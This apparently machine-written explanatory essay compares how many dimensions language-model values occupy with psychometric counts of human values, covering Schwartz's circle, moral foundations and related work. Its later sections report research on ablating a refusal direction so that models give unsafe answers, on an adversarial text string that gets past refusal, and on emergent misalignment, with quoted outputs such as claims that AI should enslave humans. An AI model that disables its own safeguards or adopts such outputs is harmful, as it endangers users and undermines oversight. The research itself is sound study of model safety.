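# How many dimensions language model values occupy, compared with the measured structure of human values

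## What it means to count the dimensions of values

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To build a chat assistant, developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. An instruction-tuned model declines some requests, favours some outcomes over others, and rates some actions as better than others when asked. Researchers call these tendencies the model's values. The term describes patterns in the model's answers and choices, and doesn't imply that the model cares about anything.

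Researchers looking for values inside language models have arrived at very different numbers from those measuring values in people. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found in each a single direction of internal activity that switches refusal on and off. Psychologists report more structure in people. Shalom Schwartz's refined theory places 19 values on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses this theory as a template for detecting values in text. Moral foundations theory, a rival account, lists five or six basic moral concerns.

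The "one" for a model and the "nineteen" for a person come from different procedures, and "dimension" can refer to at least four quantities, which may differ even for the same system. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's values are far simpler than a person's.

### Directions inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running list is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. If a token starts with the list h₀, then after layer ℓ the list is

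h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added).

The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A model's state at any moment is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The individual coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve every coordinate. An activation direction is a line through this space, and one can push the state along it or measure how far along it the state already lies.

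The commonest way to find a direction is to take a difference in means. The researcher assembles a contrast set, two groups of texts that differ in the property under study, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector at every layer and at several token positions, tested each one on a further 32 instructions of each kind, and kept the single vector that controlled refusal best while otherwise changing the model least. Subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, however complicated the difference between the groups, so the "one" in "one direction" comes partly from the method. The finding is that this one vector can control refusal.

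*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) builds 1,036 difference-in-means vectors from pairs of synthetic stories. It treats a concept and its opposite together as the unit, because the same concept can give a different direction when set against a different opposite. A direction for honesty is therefore always relative to a chosen opposite, such as deception or tact.

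With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene on it in two ways. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

steering: h′ = h + αr

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here α sets the strength of the steering, r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and the dot product r̂ · h is the state's position along the direction. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both methods can be applied to several directions at once, which makes it possible to count dimensions.

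Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart. A cosine of 0.4 between two supposedly separate values needs an explanation, because random directions would rarely produce it.

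All these tools assume that concepts correspond to directions. There is a lot of evidence for the weak form of this assumption, that some concepts do, but the strong form, that all of them do, has known counterexamples. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also argue that such a claim is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the data set and the exact definition of the concept, which is hard to do for a word like "fairness".

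With a sparse autoencoder, no one has to choose the contrast beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to represent each activation using a few features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activation from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. The dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions, because researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. The researcher fixes the size of the dictionary in advance, usually as a whole-number multiple of the number of activation dimensions (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so a dictionary with a million entries is not evidence that the model has a million concepts.

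### Variation across answers

Psychologists instead start from a table with one row per respondent and one column per question, and they look at which columns rise and fall together.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted mixture of columns along which the rows differ most, then for the mixture that captures most of what is left, and so on. Each principal component comes with an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for. If there are 15 questions there are up to 15 components, and the practical issue is how many of them matter. One summary is the participation ratio, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies to 15 survey questions:

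PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues. If the variation is spread evenly the ratio is 15; if all the answers move together it is close to 1. The same arithmetic works on any collection of vectors, including activation directions, so interpretability researchers have borrowed it.

Factor analysis makes a stronger assumption than principal component analysis, which describes whatever variation is in the table, including noise. Factor analysis treats each answer as the sum of a few unobserved variables, called factors, that influence answers to many questions, and a remainder specific to that question. The factors are a guess about what produces the variation the answers share.

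Neither technique determines how many dimensions to keep, so analysts usually decide with parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size, with unrelated columns, and computes their eigenvalues. Random columns correlate a little by chance, especially when there are few respondents, so the analyst keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, used all three techniques on a table in which the respondents were 50 language models. When a questionnaire had too few complete sets of answers for factor analysis, they used principal components instead. Samples of this size are normal in research on models but would be small in research on people.

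Multidimensional scaling places items on a map so that the distances between them match their measured dissimilarities as closely as possible. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, then checks how much the map distorts the dissimilarities. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) gives a similar map of Schwartz's values, derived from the wording of questionnaire items, with the varieties of universalism close together and the varieties of power roughly on the other side. On such a map, the number of values need not equal the number of dimensions. *Beyond Independent Labels* gives value number k the angle 2πk/19, so two coordinates are enough to place all 19 values on a circle.

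### Four counts under one name

The claim about refusal rests on a *control count*, the smallest number of directions sufficient to control a behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) says a behaviour has steering dimensionality t if control improves, or at least does not worsen, as the number of directions rises to t, and then levels off. This must hold both for adding the directions and for ablating them. A trial counts as a success only if the model's text stays coherent, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does by breaking it.

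When a researcher has extracted directions for several values, the *span count* is the number of dimensions those directions occupy together. Strictly, it is the rank of the set, the number of directions left after discarding any that are combinations of the others. The strict rank is nearly useless in practice because estimation error alone makes ten measured vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions come out as independent. Researchers instead report an effective rank, which is the participation ratio again. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74 in four models for eight vectors representing styles of reasoning such as planning, exploring and verifying, which means the eight vectors together occupied about as many dimensions as two to four equally important directions.

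Questionnaire studies report a *factor count*, the number of factors along which respondents differ. It can only be measured across a population, and it leaves out anything the population has in common. If every respondent hated torture equally, that hatred would add nothing to the factor count, even though it might shape many of their decisions.

Finally, the *description count* is the amount of information needed to specify a concept. One direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is still a list of several thousand numbers. Scherbakov and colleagues give some idea of how much data it takes to estimate that list. Vectors built from only eight stories on each side of a concept could rank a pair of unseen stories, one from each side, correctly 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, built from separate batches of eight, had a cosine similarity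 of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories a side, and to above 0.99 for vectors built from two halves of the full set of 1,000. The number of stories needed is an indirect measure of the description count, because noise in the stories also raises it. Still, a direction can be useful long before it is specified accurately, so the success of a crude vector is only weak evidence that the concept is simple.

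### A lender with five criteria

Suppose a lender rates applicants on income, savings, repayment record, time in their current job, and freedom from other debts. The lender rescales each rating so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation 1, and suppose too that the ratings follow bell curves and are unrelated to one another. The lender adds them up,

s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

and approves anyone with a score above 2, which is about 19% of applicants.

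We can study the lender the way an interpretability researcher studies a model. Subtracting the average refused applicant from the average approved one gives, by symmetry, a vector with five equal entries, so the direction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Steering by adding half a point to every rating raises the score by 2.5, which gets an average applicant the loan. Ablating the direction by subtracting each applicant's average rating from all five of their ratings makes every score 0, so nobody gets a loan. The control count is one, because this direction controls every approval and a second would add nothing.

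Steering alone proves little, because far more directions can push a decision over a threshold than can take the decision away when they are removed. In the same case, adding 2.5 points to income alone also gets the average applicant approved. But ablating income, by giving everyone an average income rating, only lowers the approval rate from about 19% to about 16%, because the other four ratings are unchanged.

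A psychologist who surveyed the applicants would instead find five dimensions. The five ratings vary independently, each principal component accounts for a fifth of the variation, and the participation ratio is 5² / 5 = 5. To get five from factor analysis, the survey would need several questions on each criterion, because factors are shared variation and unrelated columns share none. Suppose there are four questions per criterion, with answers that correlate at 0.6 within a criterion and not at all between criteria. The table of 20 questions then has five eigenvalues of 2.8 and fifteen of 0.4. With enough applicants, parallel analysis sets aside the noise specific to each question and keeps five factors. The participation ratio of the same table is about 9.6 because it includes that noise.

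The span count depends on how carefully someone builds the contrasts. Comparing applicants who differ only in income, and doing the same for each of the other criteria, gives five perpendicular directions with an effective rank of 5. But if the high-income group scores two points higher on income and one point higher on everything else, the income direction is (2, 1, 1, 1, 1). With the other contrasts built the same way, the savings direction is (1, 2, 1, 1, 1), and so on. Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.875, and the effective rank of the five is 1.2, computed from squared singular values (the counterpart of eigenvalues for a set of vectors). The lender and the applicants haven't changed; the figure is low because all five directions share a general "strong applicant" component. Subtracting the average of the five vectors from each one raises the effective rank to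 4, one short of the true figure because centring removes one dimension.

The description count for the lender's rule includes five weights and a threshold, or less if we can simply state that the weights are equal. A lender with unequal weights would have a longer rule but the same control count of one.

So the lender has one dimension and also five, and both figures are correct. But it is misleading to compare the control count of one system with the factor count of another, as happens when the single refusal direction is compared with the Schwartz circle. The same comparison would mislead even between two people, since a person with nineteen values who has to answer yes or no to a request also gives only one answer. Using the same kind of count for both systems removes some of the puzzle, perhaps much of it. We would still have to interpret any low counts that remain, such as a set of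 value directions that do lie mostly within two or three dimensions.

### Why a count might come out low

One explanation for a low control count is that the structure is real. The model may combine many considerations into a few quantities early on and keep little else. If so, the separate considerations should be hard to recover from the activations and should have no influence of their own on other decisions. If they can be recovered and do have such an influence, a low control count describes the last step of a decision and not the values that went into it. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction can steer refusal without being the model's only representation of it or a complete one.

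The low count may also come from elicitation, meaning the prompts, question formats and instructions researchers use to draw out a behaviour. Approve-or-refuse decisions show only which side of the threshold a score falls on. If the same lender had to set an interest rate or give reasons, more dimensions might appear. There is already some evidence that elicitation matters. In two fairly small models, Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control the refusals produced by safety training, but five did not reliably control refusals produced by an instruction to refuse everything. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for Schwartz's ten basic values (his original, shorter list) from both spontaneous answers and answers to prompts that assigned the model a value, and the two sets of directions overlapped only in part.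 *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variance in its directions to concepts that take a different form from one question to the next, which no single vector can capture. If elicitation explains the low count, a wider range of prompts should raise it without any change to the model.

The last possible source of the count is the measuring method. A difference in means gives one vector per contrast set. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to several sets of refusal prompts and gets one direction for each, so the number of directions is determined by the number of sets, not by the model. Loose contrasts add a common component that lowers the effective rank, as in the lender example, and small samples keep parallel analysis from detecting weaker factors. A count that changes when the analyst changes the measuring method but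 keeps the same model and prompts is a sign of this problem.

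## How many dimensions human values have

Psychologists have variously counted two, three, four, six, seven, ten, 19 and 36 dimensions of human values, sometimes reaching different counts from the same set of survey answers. The counts differ mostly because researchers chose different questions and statistical methods, and partly because some compared whole societies instead of individual people.

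### Thirty-six ranked values

In 1973 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values. Eighteen are states a person might hope to reach, such as freedom, equality and salvation, and eighteen are ways of behaving, such as courage and obedience. Respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guides to their own lives. Rokeach thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce the 36 to fewer factors, and researchers who have tried have had no consistent success. *The structure of terminal and instrumental values* (Feather and Peay, 1975) applied multidimensional scaling to the rankings of students at two Australian institutions, and Charles Johnston made another attempt in 1995.

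Rokeach's procedure tends to make values look independent, so the low correlations between them don't show that people's values have 36 independent dimensions. Rokeach had cut down a much longer list by keeping the values that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another, so the low correlations are partly a result of the selection. Ranking lowers the correlations further, because a respondent who moves one value up the list has to move others down. In a list of 18, this forces the average correlation between values to about −1/17, or −0.06, whatever the respondents believe.

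Each value also gets only a short phrase, which people read in different ways. Gibbins and Walker, in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey* (1993), suggested various interpretations of the 18 end-states to 71 people and asked which ones matched their thoughts while they were ranking. For all but one of the values, the interpretations split into more than one factor. Gibbins and Walker concluded that the values look independent because the survey measures each of them badly. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

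observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the answers that isn't noise. If two values have a true correlation of 0.7 but the survey measures each with a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is only 0.28. Noisy questions can therefore make a count of dimensions too high, unlike loose contrasts, which can make it too low, as in the lender example.

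Huismans and van Schuur (2010), in *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values*, attribute the earlier failure to find a stable structure mostly to ranking. Researchers had preferred ranking because nearly everyone calls nearly every value important, so priorities seemed more informative than ratings. According to Huismans and van Schuur, a stable structure appeared only when Schwartz had people rate each value separately. Ranking is probably not the whole explanation, since Schwartz also had a theory about which values should go together.

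### Schwartz's circle

In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987), Schwartz and Bilsky started from Rokeach's survey but derived eight kinds of value from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the welfare and survival of groups. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), they found the same seven kinds in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States that they had found earlier in Germany and Israel. Schwartz's *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) drew on 20 countries and listed ten kinds. Schwartz and several colleagues extended the list to nineteen in 2012.

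Schwartz arranges values in a circle according to which ones a person can pursue with the same action. Taking up motorcycle racing serves both stimulation and hedonism but works against security, so stimulation and hedonism are neighbours and security lies across from them. Neighbouring values blend into one another like the hues on a colour circle, which makes any line between them partly a convention. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) notes that researchers have divided the circle into as few as two broad values and as many as nineteen narrow ones, depending on how much precision they wanted. Schwartz therefore chose nineteen for its level of detail and didn't derive it from a factor analysis.

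| Group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern for all people; tolerance; protecting nature |
| | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting others |
| | Tradition | Tradition |
| | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
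| | Achievement | Achievement |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
| | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| On a border between groups | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| | | Humility; face (keeping up one's public image) |

The four groups form the two usual axes of the circle, with openness to change opposite conservation on one and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence on the other. Schwartz and Cieciuch mention other axes for the same plane, such as personal versus social focus or growth versus self-protection. The choice of axes doesn't change where the values sit relative to each other, just as rotating the coordinates of the residual stream doesn't change a model's behaviour.

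Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. The survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so Schwartz replaced it with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never uses the word "values". Each question describes a person who considers something important, such as caring for nature, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. Versions with 40 and 21 questions cover the ten values, and a revised version with 57 questions has three for each of the nineteen.

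### How nineteen values fit on a plane

Suppose that each value sits at its own angle θₖ on a circle, and that two numbers describe a person's priorities: a, for openness over conservation, and b, for self-transcendence over self-enhancement. The person's rating of value k is then

xₖ = a cos θₖ + b sin θₖ

If a and b are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours correlate strongly, values a quarter of the way round don't correlate at all, and opposites have a correlation of −1. Multidimensional scaling then converts each correlation r into a distance, for instance

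d = √(2(1 − r))

When r is the cosine of an angle, d is exactly the straight-line distance between two points separated by that angle on a circle of radius 1. The program therefore draws a circle even though it is not set up to look for one. With real data the circle is rougher, and researchers usually set the program to preserve only the order of the distances.

People who rate one value highly also tend to rate the others highly, which adds a common component to all of a person's ratings. If this component varies as much from person to person as a and b do, the correlation between opposite values rises from −1 to 0, and no two values correlate negatively. The map keeps its shape whether or not the analyst first subtracts each person's average rating, because the common component shrinks all the distances by the same factor. A principal component analysis of the raw ratings would count the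 common component as a third dimension, often the largest.

In this simple model, nineteen equally spaced values are 19 degrees apart and neighbours correlate at 0.95. Although the values have different positions, a and b account for every rating, so the ratings vary along only two dimensions. Telling neighbours apart would take a great many respondents. If psychologists can separate them in samples of a few hundred, each value probably has some variation of its own that a and b don't capture.

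If the plane accounts for 70% of the variation in each value and the other 30% is specific to that value, neighbouring values correlate at 0.66. The correlation matrix of the nineteen scores then has two eigenvalues of 6.95 and seventeen of 0.3, which give a participation ratio of 3.7. If three questions measure each value and correlate with one another at 0.5, the correlation matrix of all 57 questions has two eigenvalues of 10.9, seventeen of 0.95 and thirty-eight of 0.5.

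The seventeen eigenvalues of 0.95 come from real differences between the values and are well above the 0.5 expected from noise alone. Parallel analysis would still discard them all, because the largest eigenvalues of a random table are above 1. It would report two dimensions in a population where all nineteen values are distinct. Two is a good answer for someone who wants people's main priorities, but nineteen is better for someone who needs the 30% that those priorities miss.

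### Tests across cultures

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the nineteen values, giving the revised questionnaire to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions. When they pooled the groups, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order around the circle. They then made a separate map for each group, rotated it to match the pooled one, and measured the agreement with Tucker's phi, which is 1 for a perfect match. A phi above 0.90 counts as a match and one below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, with an average phi of 0.964. On the second dimension, 40 groups matched and the average was 0.930, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85.

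This is strong evidence for the order of the values but much weaker evidence for the number of dimensions, because Schwartz and Cieciuch limited the maps to two dimensions from the start, so the maps couldn't show a third. The benchmark also came from the same respondents, although no single group had more than a forty-ninth of the influence on it.

Schwartz and Cieciuch used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether people distinguish neighbouring values. In this method, the researcher specifies in advance which questions belong to which factor, then checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. They fitted a separate model for each of the four groups of values. The model for the six self-transcendence values, which include humility, passed in almost all the cultural groups. The models for openness and conservation passed in more than 80% of them.

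The model for the three self-enhancement values (achievement, dominance and resources) fit less well. Its root mean square error of approximation, a common index of misfit, was acceptable in only 22 of the 49 groups. Small changes to the model made the fit acceptable in the other groups, but a good fit is weaker evidence for a model that has been adjusted to the data. Part of the misfit came from wording, since two of the three questions on a value were sometimes closer to each other in meaning than to the third. Fit was also poorer in less developed countries. On another common measure, it had a correlation of 0.55 with the Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people living with scarcity and threat may draw fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest. If they are right, the number of separable values differs between human populations, and there is no single human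 figure for a language model to match.

Some of the nineteen values are also hard to measure reliably. Humility reached the modest reliability threshold of 0.60 in only 4 groups and personal security in 16, while fifteen of the values reached it in at least 41. Humility still appeared where Schwartz had placed it on the circle, between conservation and self-transcendence, so a value's position can be well supported even when its scale is poor.

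Earlier tests of the ten-value version had similar results. Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, analyzed 88 samples from 40 countries and found that the ten types and both axes were widespread. Of the individual values respondents rated, 44 had much the same meaning across cultures. In the average sample, though, about 16% of the individual values fell outside the type Schwartz had assigned them to. More recently, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57 questions to 9,590 people in China and found that the questionnaire consistently measured both the nineteen values and the four groups.

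Fewer questions give a lower count. *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) explains that the European Social Survey's designers wanted Schwartz's ten values because surveys had usually pieced values together from attitudes to religion, politics or work, without a theory of the underlying motivations. The survey uses the 21-question version, which has only about two questions per value. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report that in early factor analyses of these answers, neighbouring values had estimated correlations close to 1 or even above it. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate above it means that the data can't support two separate factors. Other analysts merged neighbouring values until they had seven, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) recounts. The theory and much of the population stayed the same, but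 the count fell because the questionnaire was short.

The circle has also failed to appear when researchers measured values from people's writing. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (2022) scored values in life stories and found conformity and security at opposite ends of the first dimension, although the theory places them next to each other. Benevolence landed near achievement and power, which the theory places across the circle from it. The problem may be how the text was scored rather than the theory. Research on language models also relies heavily on scored text, so a missing circle there could have the same cause.

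### One set of answers, several counts

The clearest demonstration that the method affects the number of dimensions found comes from Mannheim, Germany. *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's …?* (Borg, Hermann and colleagues, 2019) used a survey sent to a random sample of 9,998 residents, of whom 3,272 replied. The survey included the 21 portrait questions and a second questionnaire from German sociology. The sociologist Helmut Klages had developed a rival account in which values have three dimensions: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism.

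Borg and colleagues applied Klages's usual method, principal component analysis with three components, to Schwartz's questions and got Klages's three dimensions. The standard rules for choosing the number of components, such as parallel analysis, gave four or five. With four, the components matched Schwartz's four groups of values. Borg and colleagues then averaged the answers into ten value scores, used multidimensional scaling, and got Schwartz's circle in two dimensions. The map's stress, which measures how much it distorts the original dissimilarities, was 0.029, where 0 means no distortion.

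The same people's answers to the same 21 questions supported two, three, four or five dimensions. Borg and colleagues prefer the circle, partly because factor analysis describes a space by the axes that span it and so can't show a shape within it. They also argue that it is easier to add new values to the circle. When they added "peace of mind" from the sociological questionnaire, it fitted into the existing map, whereas factor analysis tends to produce more factors as researchers add more kinds of question.

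This second argument has a limit, because a map with a fixed number of dimensions has to put a new value somewhere, even if it fits poorly. A better test is how much the new value distorts the map. Religion caused by far the most distortion of any value in a joint map of both questionnaires, and it repeatedly formed its own component in the component analyses. It sat near tradition, conformity and security, as expected, but Borg and colleagues concluded that part of it is unique. Religion is therefore a good candidate for a human value that needs a dimension outside the plane.

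The count can also be reduced to one, because a single number is enough to specify a person's position on a circle. Huismans and van Schuur tried this with 267 Dutch first-year students. They marked each student as above or below average on each of the ten values, found the longest unbroken run of low values around the circle, and placed the student at the middle of the remaining high values. If two runs of low values tied for longest, they used the longest run of high values instead. They could score 92% of the students this way.

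That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same rules give a score to 920 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten highs and lows. Tossing a coin for each value would produce a pattern with a score 90% of the time. The link with religiosity is better evidence. Religiosity rose and fell around the circle in the wave that Schwartz's theory implies, highest near tradition and lowest near hedonism. Position on the circle accounted for 18% of the variation in how religious the students considered themselves. One number captures something real about a person's values, but it leaves out how strongly the person holds them and anything that lies off the circle.

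### Moral foundations and perceived harm

Schwartz's theory is the most common choice in cross-cultural work. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of measures, found 34 articles that used it and ten that used moral foundations. Another rival, the functional theory of values, sorts 18 values into six types. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018), those six types were measured no more reliably than the nineteen values in the revised Schwartz questionnaire, with reliabilities of 0.56 to 0.69 compared with 0.59 to 0.87.

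Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, covers only what people treat as morally right and wrong. A person may value excitement or wealth without thinking that others have a duty to seek them. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues raised the number to six by splitting fairness into equality, meaning equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match contributions.

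The foundations are correlated. People who put a lot of weight on care tend to do the same for fairness, and concerns for loyalty, authority and purity also tend to go together. Researchers often reduce the original five foundations to two groups for this reason, one about protecting individuals and the other about holding communities together. The count again depends on the level of detail. If foundations in the same group correlated at 0.5 and foundations in different groups at 0.1, for instance, the five would have a participation ratio of 3.5, which is between the number of groups and the number of foundations.

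Kurt Gray and colleagues have proposed a much lower figure, arguing that people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim. On this view, disloyalty and impurity seem wrong because people see harm in them, whether to a family, a nation or a soul. Gray and others point out that people who condemn supposedly victimless acts often name a victim when asked. But people may think of the victim afterwards to justify a verdict they have already reached. Also, if anything that strikes a person as wrong can count as harm, no observation could contradict the theory.

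The two sides disagree about psychology, but their numbers conflict less than they appear to. Gray's one dimension is the final quantity that decides a verdict, while Haidt's five are the concerns on which people differ. Two people could both condemn whatever they see as harmful but disagree about whether flag-burning is harmful, and a questionnaire given to many such people could still yield five or six factors. The lender similarly combines five criteria into one score. If Gray is right about people, finding a single direction that turns a model's refusals on or off wouldn't by itself show that the model differs from them.

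### Differences between societies

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map has two axes, like Schwartz's circle, but each point on it is a society. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made it from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which cover dozens of countries. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and individual freedom. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes account for more than 70% of the cross-national variation in ten indicators.

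That 70% refers to differences between national averages, not differences between individual people's values. Suppose that trust and tolerance are unrelated among people within any one country, but that both become more common as countries grow richer. Researchers surveying people in one country would find two dimensions. If they compared national averages instead, they would find only one, because trust and tolerance would rise together and averaging would have removed most of the differences between individuals.

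Even at the national level, one dimension may be enough. Later calculations suggested only weak support for dividing the data into two factors, and in 2018 Inglehart found that a single factor was sufficient to reflect modernisation. Analysts usually rotate factors to make them easier to interpret, but Agner Fog's 2020 review of cross-cultural studies concluded that this practice had hidden how similar the studies' results were. Without rotation, the strongest dimension on the Inglehart–Welzel map runs diagonally from traditional and survival-oriented societies to secular and self-expressive ones, and it follows economic and social development. Within each country, citizens' values could still vary along any number of dimensions.

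## The view that one direction carries refusal and misalignment

The lowest counts of model values come from experiments that change a single direction in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along that direction makes the model refuse a harmless request or recommend a crime, and removing the direction makes the behaviour much rarer. The simplest reading is that safety training makes all of a model's good behaviour depend on one internal quantity, rather than on separate commitments to honesty, the law and other people's welfare that the model could lose one at a time.

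### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues made the first strong case for this view in 2024. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The models' developers had used two kinds of safety training, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

Arditi and colleagues extracted a direction from each model using harmful and harmless instructions, then tested it on new ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and almost none of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction at every layer sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

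The size of the effect varied between model families. On a separate set of 159 harmful behaviours, three Qwen models gave harmful answers 7 to 10% of the time before ablation and 78 to 84% after it. Three Llama 2 models went from at or near zero to between 4 and 23%. Those tests included each model's system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Without it, the Llama 2 figures after ablation were between 61 and 80%. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content didn't fully explain the difference.

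Ablating the direction left nearly all the models' scores about the same on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which models often refuse to discuss.

Attackers can also sometimes get a harmful answer by adding a string of apparently meaningless text to a request. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string moved the activations along the refusal direction to about their level for a harmless request, while random text of the same length had little effect. Because the attack changes only the text, this suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model.

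They call the work an existence proof, think that better ways of finding the direction probably exist, and warn that larger or proprietary models may differ. They also don't claim to know what the direction represents. It controls refusal, but it could represent harm or danger, as the yoga answer suggests, or something with no simple name. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that later groups found families of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness.

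### Emergent misalignment

The evidence that one dimension might govern more than refusal comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

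Training on insecure code alone isn't enough to cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the group's 2025 preprint, reports that the effect disappears if the users in the training examples say they want insecure code for a computer security class. It also reports that models that learned to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

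The effect also occurs in models from different developers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and alignment scores fell in all four.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching right answers didn't. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

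Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples of them. Broad misalignment appeared again in many of the fields. A reward is only a number, so it carries very little information about how to be malicious. They suggest that broad misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This is a good argument for a shared dimension, and it doesn't rely on any method of finding directions.

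### Finding the direction

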